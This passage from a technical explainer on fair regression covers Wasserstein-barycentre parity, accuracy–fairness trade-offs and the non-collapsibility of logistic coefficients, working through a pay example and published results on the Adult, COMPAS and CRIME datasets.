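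Which group needs more data depends on what the user already knows. If the user knows how the features vary within each group, it is better to collect more outcomes from the group with more weight, noisier outcomes or more variable features. If the user has to estimate that variation too, and the groups' coefficients are very different, similar sample sizes are better. Fallah and colleagues give the example of a lender that can learn about applicants only from its own records, and so should collect repayment data on about the same number of borrowers from each group.

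## Equal distributions instead of equal averages

Fair features give every group the same average prediction, but one group's predictions can still be more spread out than another's. Suppose education in the pay example has a standard deviation of 1.0 among immigrants and 0.6 among natives. Nothing else changes, so average education is still 0.6 for natives and −0.6 for immigrants, and pay is still 2X + S plus noise. The fair-feature regression still predicts 2R, which averages zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 2.0 among immigrants and 1.2 among natives.

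If education follows a normal distribution in each group, 16% of immigrants and 5% of natives have a prediction above 2, so strong parity fails even though weak parity holds.

As with Feldman and colleagues' repaired features, the spreads can also differ because the features are correlated differently in each group.

### Comparing groups rank by rank

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. To compute it for two groups of equal size, one sorts the predictions in each group from lowest to highest, pairs those with the same rank, and averages the squared differences. The distance is the square root of this average. If three natives have predictions of 3, 5 and 9 and three immigrants have 1, 3 and 5, the differences are 2, 2 and 4, and the squared distance is 8. In general,

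W² = average over all ranks u of (Q₁(u) − Q₂(u))²

where Q₁(u) and Q₂(u) are the predictions at rank u in the two groups, with ranks running from 0 to 1. The formal definition takes the smallest average squared difference over all possible pairings, and for single numbers the sorted pairing is always the best.

The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. It comes from averaging the groups' predictions at each rank, which gives 2, 4 and 7 in the small example.

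For normal distributions, only the averages m and the standard deviations σ matter:

W² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The barycentre is then also normal, and its average and standard deviation are the weighted averages of the groups' averages and standard deviations. In the pay example, the full regression's predictions have an average of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2 among natives, and an average of −2.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0 among immigrants. The barycentre has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.6.

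### The best prediction under strong parity

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently found the most accurate predictor that satisfies strong parity. It starts from f(X, S), the best possible prediction from the features and the attribute. For each person, it finds the rank u of this prediction within the person's own group, looks up the prediction at the same rank in every group, and averages the results:

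fair prediction = p₁Q₁(u) + p₂Q₂(u) + …

The weights p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the population. Feldman and colleagues' repair also matches ranks, but it treats each feature separately and takes a median. Here, the matching applies to the finished prediction, so it also removes group differences that come from how the features combine.

Suppose that 80% of workers are natives, and that a native and an immigrant with the same rank in their groups have predicted pay of 10 and 6. Both now get a prediction of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Chzhen and colleagues point out that paying such a pair fairly costs more, here 18.4 instead of 16. But there are four natives for every immigrant, and the total for all five workers is 46 before and after, so average predicted pay in the whole population does not change.

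*A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) considers two alternatives to weighting the groups by size. Equal weights would give everybody in the example 8, which lowers the total for the five workers from 46 to 40. Weights inversely proportional to group size would give everybody 6.8, which lowers the total to 34. The totals fall because both alternatives reduce the majority's predictions by more than weighting by size does.

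The method can adjust any model's predictions using only features and group membership, without outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, however poor the original model is, the largest difference between two groups' shares of predictions below any cut-off is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller group in the data used for the adjustment. This bound is 0.06 for 10,000 people, but 0.6 for 100, which guarantees very little. The proof requires that no predictions are tied, so the researchers add a tiny random number to each prediction.

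### What strong parity adds to the loss

Le Gouic and colleagues show that the increase in average squared error equals the average squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' original distributions of predictions and the barycentre. Their result also covers other fairness criteria that depend only on these distributions. The increase is then the smallest average squared distance the distributions must move to meet the criterion.

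Weak parity only requires moving each distribution up or down until the averages agree. This raises the mean squared error by the variance of the group averages, which is 2.2² = 4.84 in the pay example and matches the loss under the R² identity. With normal distributions, strong parity also adds the variance of the groups' standard deviations, which are 1.2 and 2.0, so the error rises by a further 0.4² = 0.16. R² falls from 0.883 in the full regression to 0.318 with equal averages and 0.299 with equal distributions, so most of the loss in this example comes from equalising the averages.

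### One scaling factor for each group

For linear models with normally distributed features, ranks are unnecessary. Tierny and colleagues derive a formula that uses only averages and standard deviations. With one feature, the prediction for a person in group s is

Ŷ = m̄ + (σ̄ / σₛ) × b × (X − X̄ₛ)

Here b is the coefficient from the full regression, X̄ₛ is the group's average on the feature, and σₛ is the standard deviation of the full regression's predictions in the group. m̄ is the weighted average of the groups' average predictions, and σ̄ is the weighted average of their standard deviations. With several features, the same factor σ̄/σₛ multiplies every coefficient in the group, so the ratios between the coefficients stay the same.

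In the pay example, σ̄ is 1.6. The coefficient of education becomes 2 × 1.6 / 1.2 = 2.67 for natives and 2 × 1.6 / 2.0 = 1.6 for immigrants. If the two standard deviations were equal, both factors would be 1 and we would get the fair-feature regression, which would then also satisfy strong parity.

Pay rises by 2 per unit of education in both groups, but this formula uses 2.67 for natives and 1.6 for immigrants. An employer using it would have to explain why another year of school raises a native's predicted pay by two thirds more than an immigrant's. The fair-feature regression treats the groups differently only in the amount it subtracts for each.

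The formula equalises averages and standard deviations, so it equalises whole distributions only if they have the same shape, as normal distributions do. If education is normally distributed among natives but clusters at two levels among immigrants, the distributions of predictions will still differ between the groups, and the analyst has to match ranks instead.

Two earlier formulas rest on different assumptions. Chzhen and Schreuder study a linear model in which the features are independent of the protected attribute and only the intercept differs between groups. The best fair prediction then averages the intercepts, which in the pay example gives 2X and removes only the direct effect. According to Tierny and colleagues, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023) allow groups to have different average features and different coefficients, but assume uncorrelated features that vary equally in every group.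 With a single feature and equally large groups, coefficients of 3 and 1 would both become 2. This is the same rule of dividing by the group's own standard deviation and multiplying by the average standard deviation. Tierny and colleagues' model is more general in letting the features vary differently between groups, but less general in assuming common coefficients, and the rank-matching result covers both models.

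### Four sources of unfairness

Tierny and colleagues measure unfairness by the average squared Wasserstein distance to the barycentre. For a linear prediction bX + gS plus a constant, with normal features, they split it into four parts:

unfairness = g² Var(S) + Var(bX̄ₛ) + 2g Cov(S, bX̄ₛ) + Var(σₛ)

The variances and the covariance are taken across groups. The first part is direct, the second comes from the groups' different average features, and the third is an interaction between the two. The fourth part, called structural, comes from differences between groups in how much the features vary and how they are correlated.

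| Prediction | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Structural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression, 2X + S | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.40 | 0.16 | 5.00 |
| Attribute-blind regression, 2.58X | 0 | 2.39 | 0 | 0.27 | 2.66 |
| Fair coefficients on original features, 2X | 0 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| Fair-feature regression, 2X − 1.2S | 1.44 | 1.44 | −2.88 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Almost half of the full regression's unfairness is interaction, so the amount that counts as direct depends on how it is measured. The direct part is 1.00, but removing the coefficient of S reduces the total by 3.40. In the fair-feature regression, the interaction is negative and exactly cancels the other two parts that concern averages, leaving only the structural part.

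For features that are uncorrelated within groups, Tierny and colleagues also propose a simpler split that assigns each feature a share of the indirect unfairness. It leaves out the terms for pairs of features. These terms are often large when there are two groups, although Tierny and colleagues argue that they are often small. Suppose that ten features each add 0.44 to a gap of 4.4 between the groups' average predictions, and that there is no direct effect. The unfairness from the averages is 2.2² = 4.84, but the ten features' contributions are 0.22² each and add up to 0.484, so the simple split would miss nine tenths of this unfairness. It can still rank the features, but an auditor should not read its figures as shares of the total.

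### What partial parity costs

Chzhen and Schreuder derive the best trade-off between accuracy and this measure of unfairness. Let ε be the share of the original unfairness that may remain. The most accurate prediction is a mixture of the unrestricted and the strongly fair one:

Ŷ_ε = √ε × Ŷ_full + (1 − √ε) × Ŷ_fair

At every rank, this moves each group's prediction part of the way towards the barycentre. If it moves a fraction t of the way, the remaining distance is 1 − t of the original, and the unfairness, which is a squared distance, is (1 − t)² of the original. Setting this equal to ε gives t = 1 − √ε. The added squared error is t² of the full loss, so

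cost = (1 − √ε)² × full loss

No other predictor can do better. Moving the groups' distributions to those of a partly fair predictor, and from there to a common distribution, is one way of reaching full parity, and it can't be shorter than the direct way. Therefore

√(full loss) ≤ √(added error) + √(remaining unfairness)

The full loss equals the original unfairness, so the last term is at most √ε times the left side. The added error is therefore at least (1 − √ε)² times the full loss.

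| Share of unfairness kept (ε) | Gap between average predictions | Share of full loss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.299 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 81% | 0.410 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 47% | 0.610 |
| 0.25 | 2.20 | 25% | 0.737 |
| 0.50 | 3.11 | 8.6% | 0.833 |
| 0.75 | 3.81 | 1.8% | 0.873 |
| 1 | 4.40 | 0% | 0.883 |

The last column and the gaps are for the pay example with unequal spreads. Halving the unfairness incurs only 8.6% of the full loss, but it narrows the gap in average predicted pay by just 29%, from 4.40 to 3.11, because unfairness is a squared distance. Halving the gap itself incurs 25% of the full loss.

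When the groups' predictions are equally spread out, the mixture doesn't change the coefficients of the fair features and shrinks only the part that depends on S, as Scutari and colleagues' ridge method does. The prediction 2X from the original pay example lies on this curve. It keeps 30% of the unfairness and incurs 21% of the full loss.

The curve holds even for nonlinear models and non-normal features. It assumes that accuracy is measured by squared error, that the analyst knows the best possible prediction and can use S for each new person, and that predictions within each group have no ties and a finite variance. Error and unfairness must also be measured with the same group weights. The loss of accuracy is measured relative to the best prediction, so it excludes noise in the outcome.

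Estimating the model from limited data adds further error. Chzhen and Schreuder show that in their linear model with p features, K groups and n people, the lowest achievable error is, up to constant factors, the larger of two quantities. One is the usual estimation error, which is proportional to (p + K)/n. The other is the error added by requiring fairness, which is given by the formula and does not shrink with more data.

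### Results for crime, grades and blood pressure

Tierny and colleagues compared five linear models on three datasets. CRIME covers 1,994 American communities. The models predict violent crime, and the protected attribute is based on the Black share of the population. LAW contains law students' grades, and the protected attribute is race. GOSSIS contains records of more than 130,000 intensive-care patients. The models predict a blood-pressure reading, and the protected attribute is ethnicity.

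The table shows averages over 50 runs. R² is the average of the within-group values, and the error is the square root of the average squared error. The gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two groups' shares of predictions below any cut-off.

| Model | CRIME: R² | Error | Gap | LAW: R² | Error | Gap | GOSSIS: R² | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
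| Full regression | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 10.3 | 0.15 |
| Attribute-blind regression | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Averaged intercepts | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma's formula | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 12.5 | 0.13 |
| Scaling by group | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 10.4 | 0.03 |

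Scaling by group had the smallest gap on all three datasets. Tierny and colleagues report an improvement over the best competing model of 43% on CRIME, 13% on LAW and 74% on GOSSIS. The evidence for an improvement on LAW is weak, because the gaps are 0.07 for scaling by group and 0.08 for the best competing model, with standard deviations across runs of 0.02 and 0.01. Most of the unfairness in LAW is direct, so averaging the intercepts is almost enough. In GOSSIS, removing the direct effect hardly helps, while scaling by group removes four fifths of the gap with a very small increase in error.

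On CRIME, the error rises from 0.15 to 0.19, so the average squared error grows by roughly 60%. The within-group R² makes the loss look smaller because it is based on the variance of the errors in each group, which ignores any error that is the same for everyone in the group. In the original pay example, the within-group R² is 0.72 for both the full regression and the fair-feature regression, although ordinary R² falls from 0.881 to 0.305.

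The remaining gap of 0.12 on CRIME may be partly chance. If the test set contained a quarter of the communities, the same share as in the simulations, two groups of about 250 with identical distributions would still show a gap of about 0.08 on average. Features that are not normally distributed could account for the rest.

The comparison does not include a fair-feature regression, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from equalising the spreads and how much from equalising the averages, which simple subtraction also achieves.

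The experiments also measure the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, whereas the theory uses the Wasserstein distance. Chzhen and Schreuder note that multiplying all predictions by ten leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic unchanged but makes a difference in predicted pay ten times as large. The statistic suits decisions based on cut-offs, while the Wasserstein distance suits predictions of amounts of money.

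### Parity within a tolerance

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* limits the Wasserstein distance between the predictions for each pair of groups, in the units of the outcome. Its three versions limit the average, the root mean square or the maximum of the gaps between groups' predictions at the same rank. For two groups and squared error, each version has a simple solution that keeps the weighted average at every rank and changes only the gap. The first subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets gaps smaller than that amount to zero, the second multiplies all gaps by the same factor, and the third reduces only the gaps that exceed the limit, bringing them down to it.

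The table applies a limit of 4 to the full regression's predictions in the pay example with unequal spreads.

| Rank within group | Original gap | Limit on average gap | Limit on root-mean-square gap | Limit on largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th percentile | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.65 | 4.0 |
| Median | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.94 | 4.0 |
| 84th percentile | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.22 | 3.6 |

A limit on the largest gap leaves the predictions for the top 31% of each group unchanged and adjusts only those in the lower ranks, where the groups differ most.

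In a simulation with two equally large groups, 2,000 people and five features, random forests made the original predictions. Setting the root-mean-square limit at half the original distance removed almost half of the gap in new data and raised the error by about a quarter as much as full parity did. This agrees with Chzhen and Schreuder's curve, on which half the distance corresponds to exactly 25% of the increase in error under full parity. A second simulation added a difference in the upper tail of the outcome. In a representative run, limiting the largest gap left about 62% of the ranks unchanged.

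Limiting the largest gap to half its original size also gave the lowest squared error, averaged over 50 repetitions. The error was 1.39 in the first simulation, compared with about 1.55 for the other two rules, and 1.42 in the second, compared with 1.72 and 1.75. Half of the largest gap can be a much looser limit than half of the average gap, so the lower error does not make this the better rule. The predictions meet the limit in the data used for the adjustment, but may slightly exceed it for new people.

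### Parity at chosen points

A decision often depends on only a few points of the distribution. Lenders approve applicants above a cut-off, and British and European pay-reporting rules ask for medians and quartiles. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires parity only at such points. In one version, the user fixes both the cut-offs and the share of each group that must fall below them. In another, the user fixes only the cut-offs, and each group's share must equal the share in the whole population. A third version requires parity throughout a chosen range.

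The solution changes a prediction only if moving it past a cut-off helps to meet the required share and adds little enough error. In the original pay example, the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.6 in both groups, and the full regression puts 92% of natives and 8% of immigrants above a cut-off of 0. If the shares above the cut-off must be equal, the adjustment that adds the least error moves 42% of natives down to the cut-off and 42% of immigrants to just above it, so that half of each group passes. This adds 0.81 to the average squared error, about a sixth of the 4.84 that full parity adds.

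The benefit depends on the employer never changing the cut-off. If it rises to 0.5, half of the natives still pass, but only 5% of immigrants do. The gap in average predicted pay also remains large, at 3.35 instead of 4.4. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and recommend testing other points and publishing the ones used. If the user sets the cut-offs at one group's quartiles, only the other group's predictions need adjusting.

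Their experiments used simulated data on 4,000 people and the CRIME data. In the plots, parity at a few points reduced the differences there and changed the predictions less than full parity did. For the simulations, they measured how far the predictions moved from the unrestricted model's predictions, not from the actual outcomes, so the results show only indirectly how much accuracy was lost.

The theoretical guarantee also gives little support to these simulations. The method rounds predictions to a grid of K values, and the bound on the remaining disparity grows with K²/N, where N is the number of people in the adjustment data. With 201 grid values and at most 4,000 people, this ratio is above 10, while a disparity between shares cannot exceed 1. Charpentier and colleagues suggest choosing K close to the cube root of N, which is about 16 for 4,000 people. This would make the guarantee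 more useful but would round predicted pay to only 16 amounts.

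## Logistic regression: why the coefficients are only close

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an employer promotes a worker. A weighted sum of features can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it cannot serve as a probability. The regression therefore uses the sum to predict the log-odds. If p is the probability of promotion, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

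log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88% and log-odds of −2 to 12%. Increasing a feature by one unit adds its coefficient b to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by eᵇ. This multiplier, called the odds ratio, is about 2.7 when b is 1. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable.

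In linear regression, the fair-feature coefficients equal those of the full regression exactly. In logistic regression, they are usually close but not equal.

### The change comes from dropping the attribute

Suppose education and origin are related as in the pay example, X = 0.6S + U. To keep the arithmetic exact, let U be +0.8 for half of each group and −0.8 for the other half, which leaves its variance at 0.64. The log-odds of promotion are X + 0.4S.

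Replacing X with the fair feature R changes no coefficient on the features as long as S stays in the regression. Since X = R + 0.6S, the log-odds are also R + S, and education has a coefficient of 1 either way. In general,

bX + gS = bR + (g + bd)S

so the two regressions can produce exactly the same predictions, and maximum likelihood picks the same ones. This holds for any generalised linear model, meaning any regression that passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve.

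The coefficient changes in the next step, when the analyst drops S. This step would not change the coefficient in linear regression, because R is uncorrelated with S, but in logistic regression it reduces the coefficient in the example from 1 to 0.80.

| Logistic regression | Coefficient of education |
|---|---|
| Full, on X and S | 1 |
| On R and S | 1 |
| Fair-feature, on R only | 0.80 |
| Attribute-blind, on X only | 1.20 |

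The promotion rates show why:

| | R = −0.8 | R = +0.8 | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 55.0% | 85.8% | 30.8 points | 4.95 |
| Immigrants | 14.2% | 45.0% | 30.8 points | 4.95 |
| Everyone | 34.6% | 65.4% | 30.8 points | 3.58 |

The odds ratio is 4.95 in each group but 3.58 for everyone together, even though education relative to the group average is independent of origin. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Combining the groups averages their probabilities, and the odds ratio of the averaged probabilities is not the average of the groups' odds ratios. Differences in probability do average correctly, so better-educated workers are 31 percentage points more likely to get a promotion whether or not the analysis includes S.

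Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, drew sociologists' attention to the problem. Omitting a variable changes logistic coefficients even if it is unrelated to the remaining features, so one cannot compare coefficients across regressions with different variables as one would in linear regression. Buis (2015) responded with a talk, *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. Both odds ratios in the example are correct. The larger one compares workers of the same origin, and the smaller one compares workers whose origin is unknown.

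The smaller coefficient is the right one for prediction without S. If we kept the coefficient of 1 and deleted S, every worker with R = 0.8 would get a predicted probability of promotion of 69.0%, but the employer promotes only 65.4% of them.

*Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* (Karlson, Holm and Breen, 2010) distinguishes this rescaling from confounding, or omitted-variable bias. Both affect the attribute-blind coefficient. Confounding raises it from 1 to 1.24 (Cochran's formula gives 1 + 0.4 × 0.6), and rescaling then lowers it to 1.20. Only rescaling affects the fair-feature coefficient in this example.

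### How close is "similar"?

The size of the change depends mainly on v, the variance of the part of the log-odds that the analyst drops. In the example this part is 1 × S, so v is 1. A common approximation is that the coefficients shrink by the factor

1 / √(1 + 0.35v)

The approximation comes from replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape with the right scale. Averaging the normal curve over a normally distributed variable gives a flatter version of the same curve. The scale that matches the logistic and normal curves is 16√3 / (15π), and 0.35 is its square.

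The formula assumes that the dropped part follows a normal distribution and is independent of the remaining features. Origin has only two values, so the formula understates the shrinkage here:

| Coefficient of S in the regression on R and S | v | Shrinkage by the formula | Exact shrinkage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% | 20% |
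| 2 | 4 | 35% | 56% |

He and colleagues say that their proof does not cover logistic regression, but they "numerically find that coefficients are similar". They print no coefficients and do not define "similar", so a reader cannot check the claim. The claim is plausible whenever the protected attribute adds little to the log-odds once the fair features are in the regression. A difference in the coefficients would also matter less for comparisons between features, because the formula shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor. An analyst could still say, for example, that a year of education counts twice as much as a year of experience.

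Debiasing guarantees that R is uncorrelated with S, but not that it is independent of S. Suppose the fair value R is 3 for a quarter of natives and −1 for the rest, while it is −3 for a quarter of immigrants and 1 for the rest. The average is zero in both groups, so R is uncorrelated with S. If the log-odds of promotion are R − S, dropping S raises the coefficient on R from 1 to 1.28, although the formula predicts a fall of 14%. The example is extreme, but it shows that neither the size nor the direction of the change is guaranteed. An analyst can check how much the coefficient changes by fitting the regression on R with and without S.

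### Coefficients that move with the fairness setting

Scutari and colleagues extend their ridge method to generalised linear models by replacing squared error with the deviance, which is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. The log-odds are αS + βR, and the penalty again applies only to α. The bound r limits how much of the explained deviance is lost by removing αS while keeping β fixed.

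This method keeps β at the same value for every r in linear regression, but in logistic regression β grows as the bound loosens. In the promotion example, β is 0.80 when the penalty removes S completely, 0.85 when α is 0.5, and 1 when there is no penalty. Scutari and colleagues observe the same steady rise in a constructed example. They give Mood's explanation, which is that logistic regression fixes the variance of the unexplained part of the log-odds scale, so all the coefficients have to grow when S explains more.

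They add that a quasi-binomial model, which estimates that scale from the data, would keep β constant. This is wrong for the standard quasi-binomial regression, which differs from ordinary logistic regression only in its standard errors. The coefficient estimates are the same because the scale parameter cancels out of the equations that determine them.

The rule that the loss of R² equals the R² of S alone also fails. A similar measure for logistic regression is the share of the deviance that a regression accounts for. In the promotion example, this share is 20.9% for the full regression, 7.0% for the fair feature and 12.4% for origin alone. The loss is therefore 13.9 points, more than the 12.4 for origin alone. An employer therefore can't calculate the loss from records of promotion and origin before choosing any features, although it could for pay. With a cut-off of 50%, the full regression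 classifies 70.4% of workers correctly and the fair-feature regression 65.4%.

### Constraining the log-odds without changing the features

Fair features require the protected attribute of every new person. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, use it only in training. They keep the original features and restrict the coefficients instead. Their measure is the covariance between S and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes from no to yes. In logistic regression, the weighted sum of the features serves as this distance, so the restriction is

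| average of (S − S̄) × (θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂ + …) | ≤ c

The θ's are the coefficients, and the analyst chooses c. Each protected attribute has its own condition. The analyst can also reverse the problem and minimise the covariance subject to a limit on the loss of accuracy, which may suit companies that have to show a business necessity under American law.

The covariance is a substitute for the share of each group that gets a yes, which is probably what the employer cares about. Restricting those shares directly would make the problem non-convex and so harder to solve, as *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains. Equal shares don't always bring the covariance close to zero, even in a large sample, although an early version, *Fairness Constraints* (2015), justifies the substitute by saying they do. For example, if half of the natives are 3 above the boundary and half are 1 below it, while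 half of the immigrants are 1 above and half are 3 below, then half of each group gets a yes. But the average distance is +1 for natives and −1 for immigrants, so the covariance is far from zero. Zero covariance doesn't guarantee equal shares either.

### Must the coefficients all be zero?

Scutari and colleagues say that when c is zero, this method can use only features that are uncorrelated with every protected attribute. Real features nearly always have some correlation with a protected attribute, so they conclude that the method drops them all and predicts the same value for everyone.

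The restriction does not require this. With c = 0, it becomes

θ₁Cov(X₁, S) + θ₂Cov(X₂, S) + … = 0

This is a single linear equation for each protected attribute, and its terms can cancel. He et al. say more accurately that the parameters have to take "certain combinations". The claim is correct if education is the only feature, because no other term can cancel it. With ten features and one protected attribute, nine independent combinations remain.

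In the linear pay example, education and the postcode score have the same covariance with origin, so their coefficients must be equal and opposite for the covariances to cancel. The best choice is +1 for education and −1 for the postcode score. This gives an R² of 0.076, much less than the 0.305 of the fair-feature regression, which can use each worker's origin. The employer would also have to explain why a better postcode lowers predicted pay.

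Scutari and colleagues' experiments compare their logistic method with Zafar and colleagues' on three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | income above $50,000 | sex and age |
| Bank | 41,188 | customer subscribes to a deposit after a sales call | age |
| COMPAS | 5,855 | reoffending within two years | sex and race |

Scutari and colleagues measured the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. On Adult and COMPAS, the ridge method scored higher for r up to 0.05. Above 0.1 the two methods performed equally well, because the bounds no longer had an effect. On Bank the methods were equivalent at almost every setting, which Scutari and colleagues attribute to Bank having only one protected attribute. With several attributes, the ridge method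 limits their combined influence, while Zafar and colleagues' method limits each attribute separately.

At r = 0, Zafar and colleagues' method suffered what Scutari and colleagues call a "catastrophic loss" on all three. The restriction alone cannot explain this, because Bank has 19 variables and one protected attribute, and many combinations of coefficients satisfy a single equation. The solver may have failed when the permitted covariance was exactly zero. The F1 score could also exaggerate the loss, because it is zero when a model predicts no positives, and a weak but informative model of a rare outcome may predict none at a cut-off of 50%. Printing the fitted coefficients would show which explanation is right.

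The ridge method also has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to how well either method works, because it uses the protected attributes of the people in the test data. The same applies to He and colleagues' comparison of fair-feature logistic regression with Zafar and colleagues' methods on the German credit, COMPAS and Adult data. They measured the gap between groups in average predicted probability among people with the same actual outcome, and report that fair-feature regression generally had smaller gaps for a given likelihood.

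### Uncorrelated log-odds, correlated probabilities

Fair features and the restriction used by Zafar and colleagues can each make the log-odds uncorrelated with S. The probabilities may still be correlated with S because the logistic curve is nonlinear.

Suppose promotions are rare and a fair-feature regression predicts log-odds of −2 + 2R. Half of the immigrants have R = 1 and half have R = −1, while half of the natives have R = 0.6 and half have R = −0.6. The average log-odds are −2 in both groups, but the predicted probabilities average 25.9% for immigrants (50% and 1.8%) and 17.5% for natives (31.0% and 3.9%). Below 50%, the probability curve gets steeper as the log-odds rise, so raising the log-odds changes the probability more than lowering them by the same amount. The immigrants' wider spread therefore gives them a higher average probability. Weak parity holds for the log-odds but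 not for the probabilities. This mismatch cannot happen in linear regression.

He and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Adult, with age as the protected attribute, they report that fair-feature logistic regression could not reach perfect fairness. They also tested the method on artificial data with two groups, red and blue, two features and a yes-or-no outcome marked by circles and crosses:

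| | Original features | Fair features |
|---|---|---|
| Blue share of those predicted to be circles | 76.2% | 62.7% |
| Blue share of those predicted to be crosses | 36.5% | 52.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.811 |

Complete debiasing reduced the difference between the two shares from 39.7 points to 9.8. Part of the remaining difference may come from the cut-off. He and colleagues call the loss of accuracy relatively small, though the share of wrong predictions rose by almost half, from 13.0% to 18.9%. These results come from one artificial dataset, and a different arrangement of the groups would give different numbers.

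### Constraining the probabilities

Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-linearities*, solve the problem by applying the condition to the predicted probabilities. They call a logistic model corrected if a second logistic regression, of its predicted probabilities on S, gives every protected attribute a coefficient of zero. This happens exactly when the probabilities have zero covariance with each protected column.

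One way to do this is to debias the finished predictions by subtracting the part that S predicts. In the example above, with groups of equal size, this subtracts 4.2 percentage points from every immigrant's probability and adds 4.2 to every native's. The immigrants with a probability of 1.8% would end up at −2.4%, which is not a valid probability and which no logistic coefficients can produce.

Rügamer and colleagues therefore build the condition into the fitting. They maximise the likelihood subject to

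sum over everyone of (S − S̄) × p̂ = 0

for each protected column, where p̂ is the predicted probability. In a linear regression, where the prediction is the weighted sum itself, ordinary debiasing already meets this condition. In a logistic regression, the problem is non-convex and, they say, hard to solve in practice. Their algorithm adjusts the coefficients to improve the fit while steadily raising a penalty on any covariance that remains. On four benchmark datasets it took between half a second and 13 seconds.

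In the example, a regression that includes S could meet the condition by lowering all the immigrants' log-odds by 0.66, which brings their average probability down to the natives' 17.5%. The log-odds would then be correlated with origin. When the groups have different spreads, an analyst often has to choose whether the log-odds or the probabilities should be uncorrelated with S. Probabilities are usually the better choice, because people use them to make decisions and calculate expected losses.

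Rügamer and colleagues tested the method on Adult, predicting high income from age, type of employment, education, marital status, relationship and working hours. They then regressed the predictions on sex and race:

| | Coefficient before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.066 | −0.000 |
| White | 0.522 | 0.005 |
| Asian | 0.263 | 0.011 |
| Black | −0.094 | 0.008 |
| Other race | −0.165 | −0.131 |

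Before the correction, men's predicted odds of a high income were 2.9 times women's. Afterwards the odds were equal. The coefficient for "other race" hardly changed, although an exact solution would make it zero. It was not statistically significant before or after the correction, so significance tests alone would not show that the algorithm had left it uncorrected.

These coefficients describe how the predictions depend on sex and race. Rügamer and colleagues don't print the coefficients of education and the other features, so we can't tell directly from their results whether those stay similar. But the results do give a sense of scale, because a gap of 1.066 in the log-odds between two equally large groups has a variance of 0.28, which by the formula above would shrink fair-feature coefficients by about 5%.

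The correction reduced accuracy on new data only slightly:

| Dataset | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| Bank | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| COMPAS | 0.739 | 0.724 |

The paper's text gives the largest drop as 2% for COMPAS, but the largest in its table is 2.1 points for Adult. According to He and colleagues, always predicting a low income would be right about 75% of the time on Adult, so the corrected model keeps about four fifths of the uncorrected model's improvement over that rule. On a fourth dataset, about health in retirement, the correction raised the root mean squared error from 0.750 to 0.789, an 11% increase in the mean squared error. Most of the uncorrected models used the protected attributes as features, so these losses are larger than they would be in a comparison with attribute-blind models.

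Rügamer and colleagues also ran four other fairness methods on the same data, including one by Zafar and colleagues and two versions of one by Komiyama and colleagues. The predictions of all four still had a statistically significant dependence on the protected attributes. This is weak evidence against those methods, because the study set the permitted unfairness to 0.05 rather than zero, and in samples of up to 40,000 people even a small dependence is easily significant.

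Rügamer and colleagues looked for dependence that covariance cannot detect by training a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to explain the predictions using the protected attributes. After the correction, they found a significant dependence only in the Bank dataset.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

All these methods need the protected attribute, at least in training. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* estimates it instead. The method assumes that some features follow a different distribution in each hidden group, and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group. It then uses these probabilities to debias the features, and fits a logistic regression that penalises the covariance between the predicted outcome probabilities and the estimated group membership. Rügamer and colleagues set this covariance to zero, but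 here the user chooses how heavily to penalise it.

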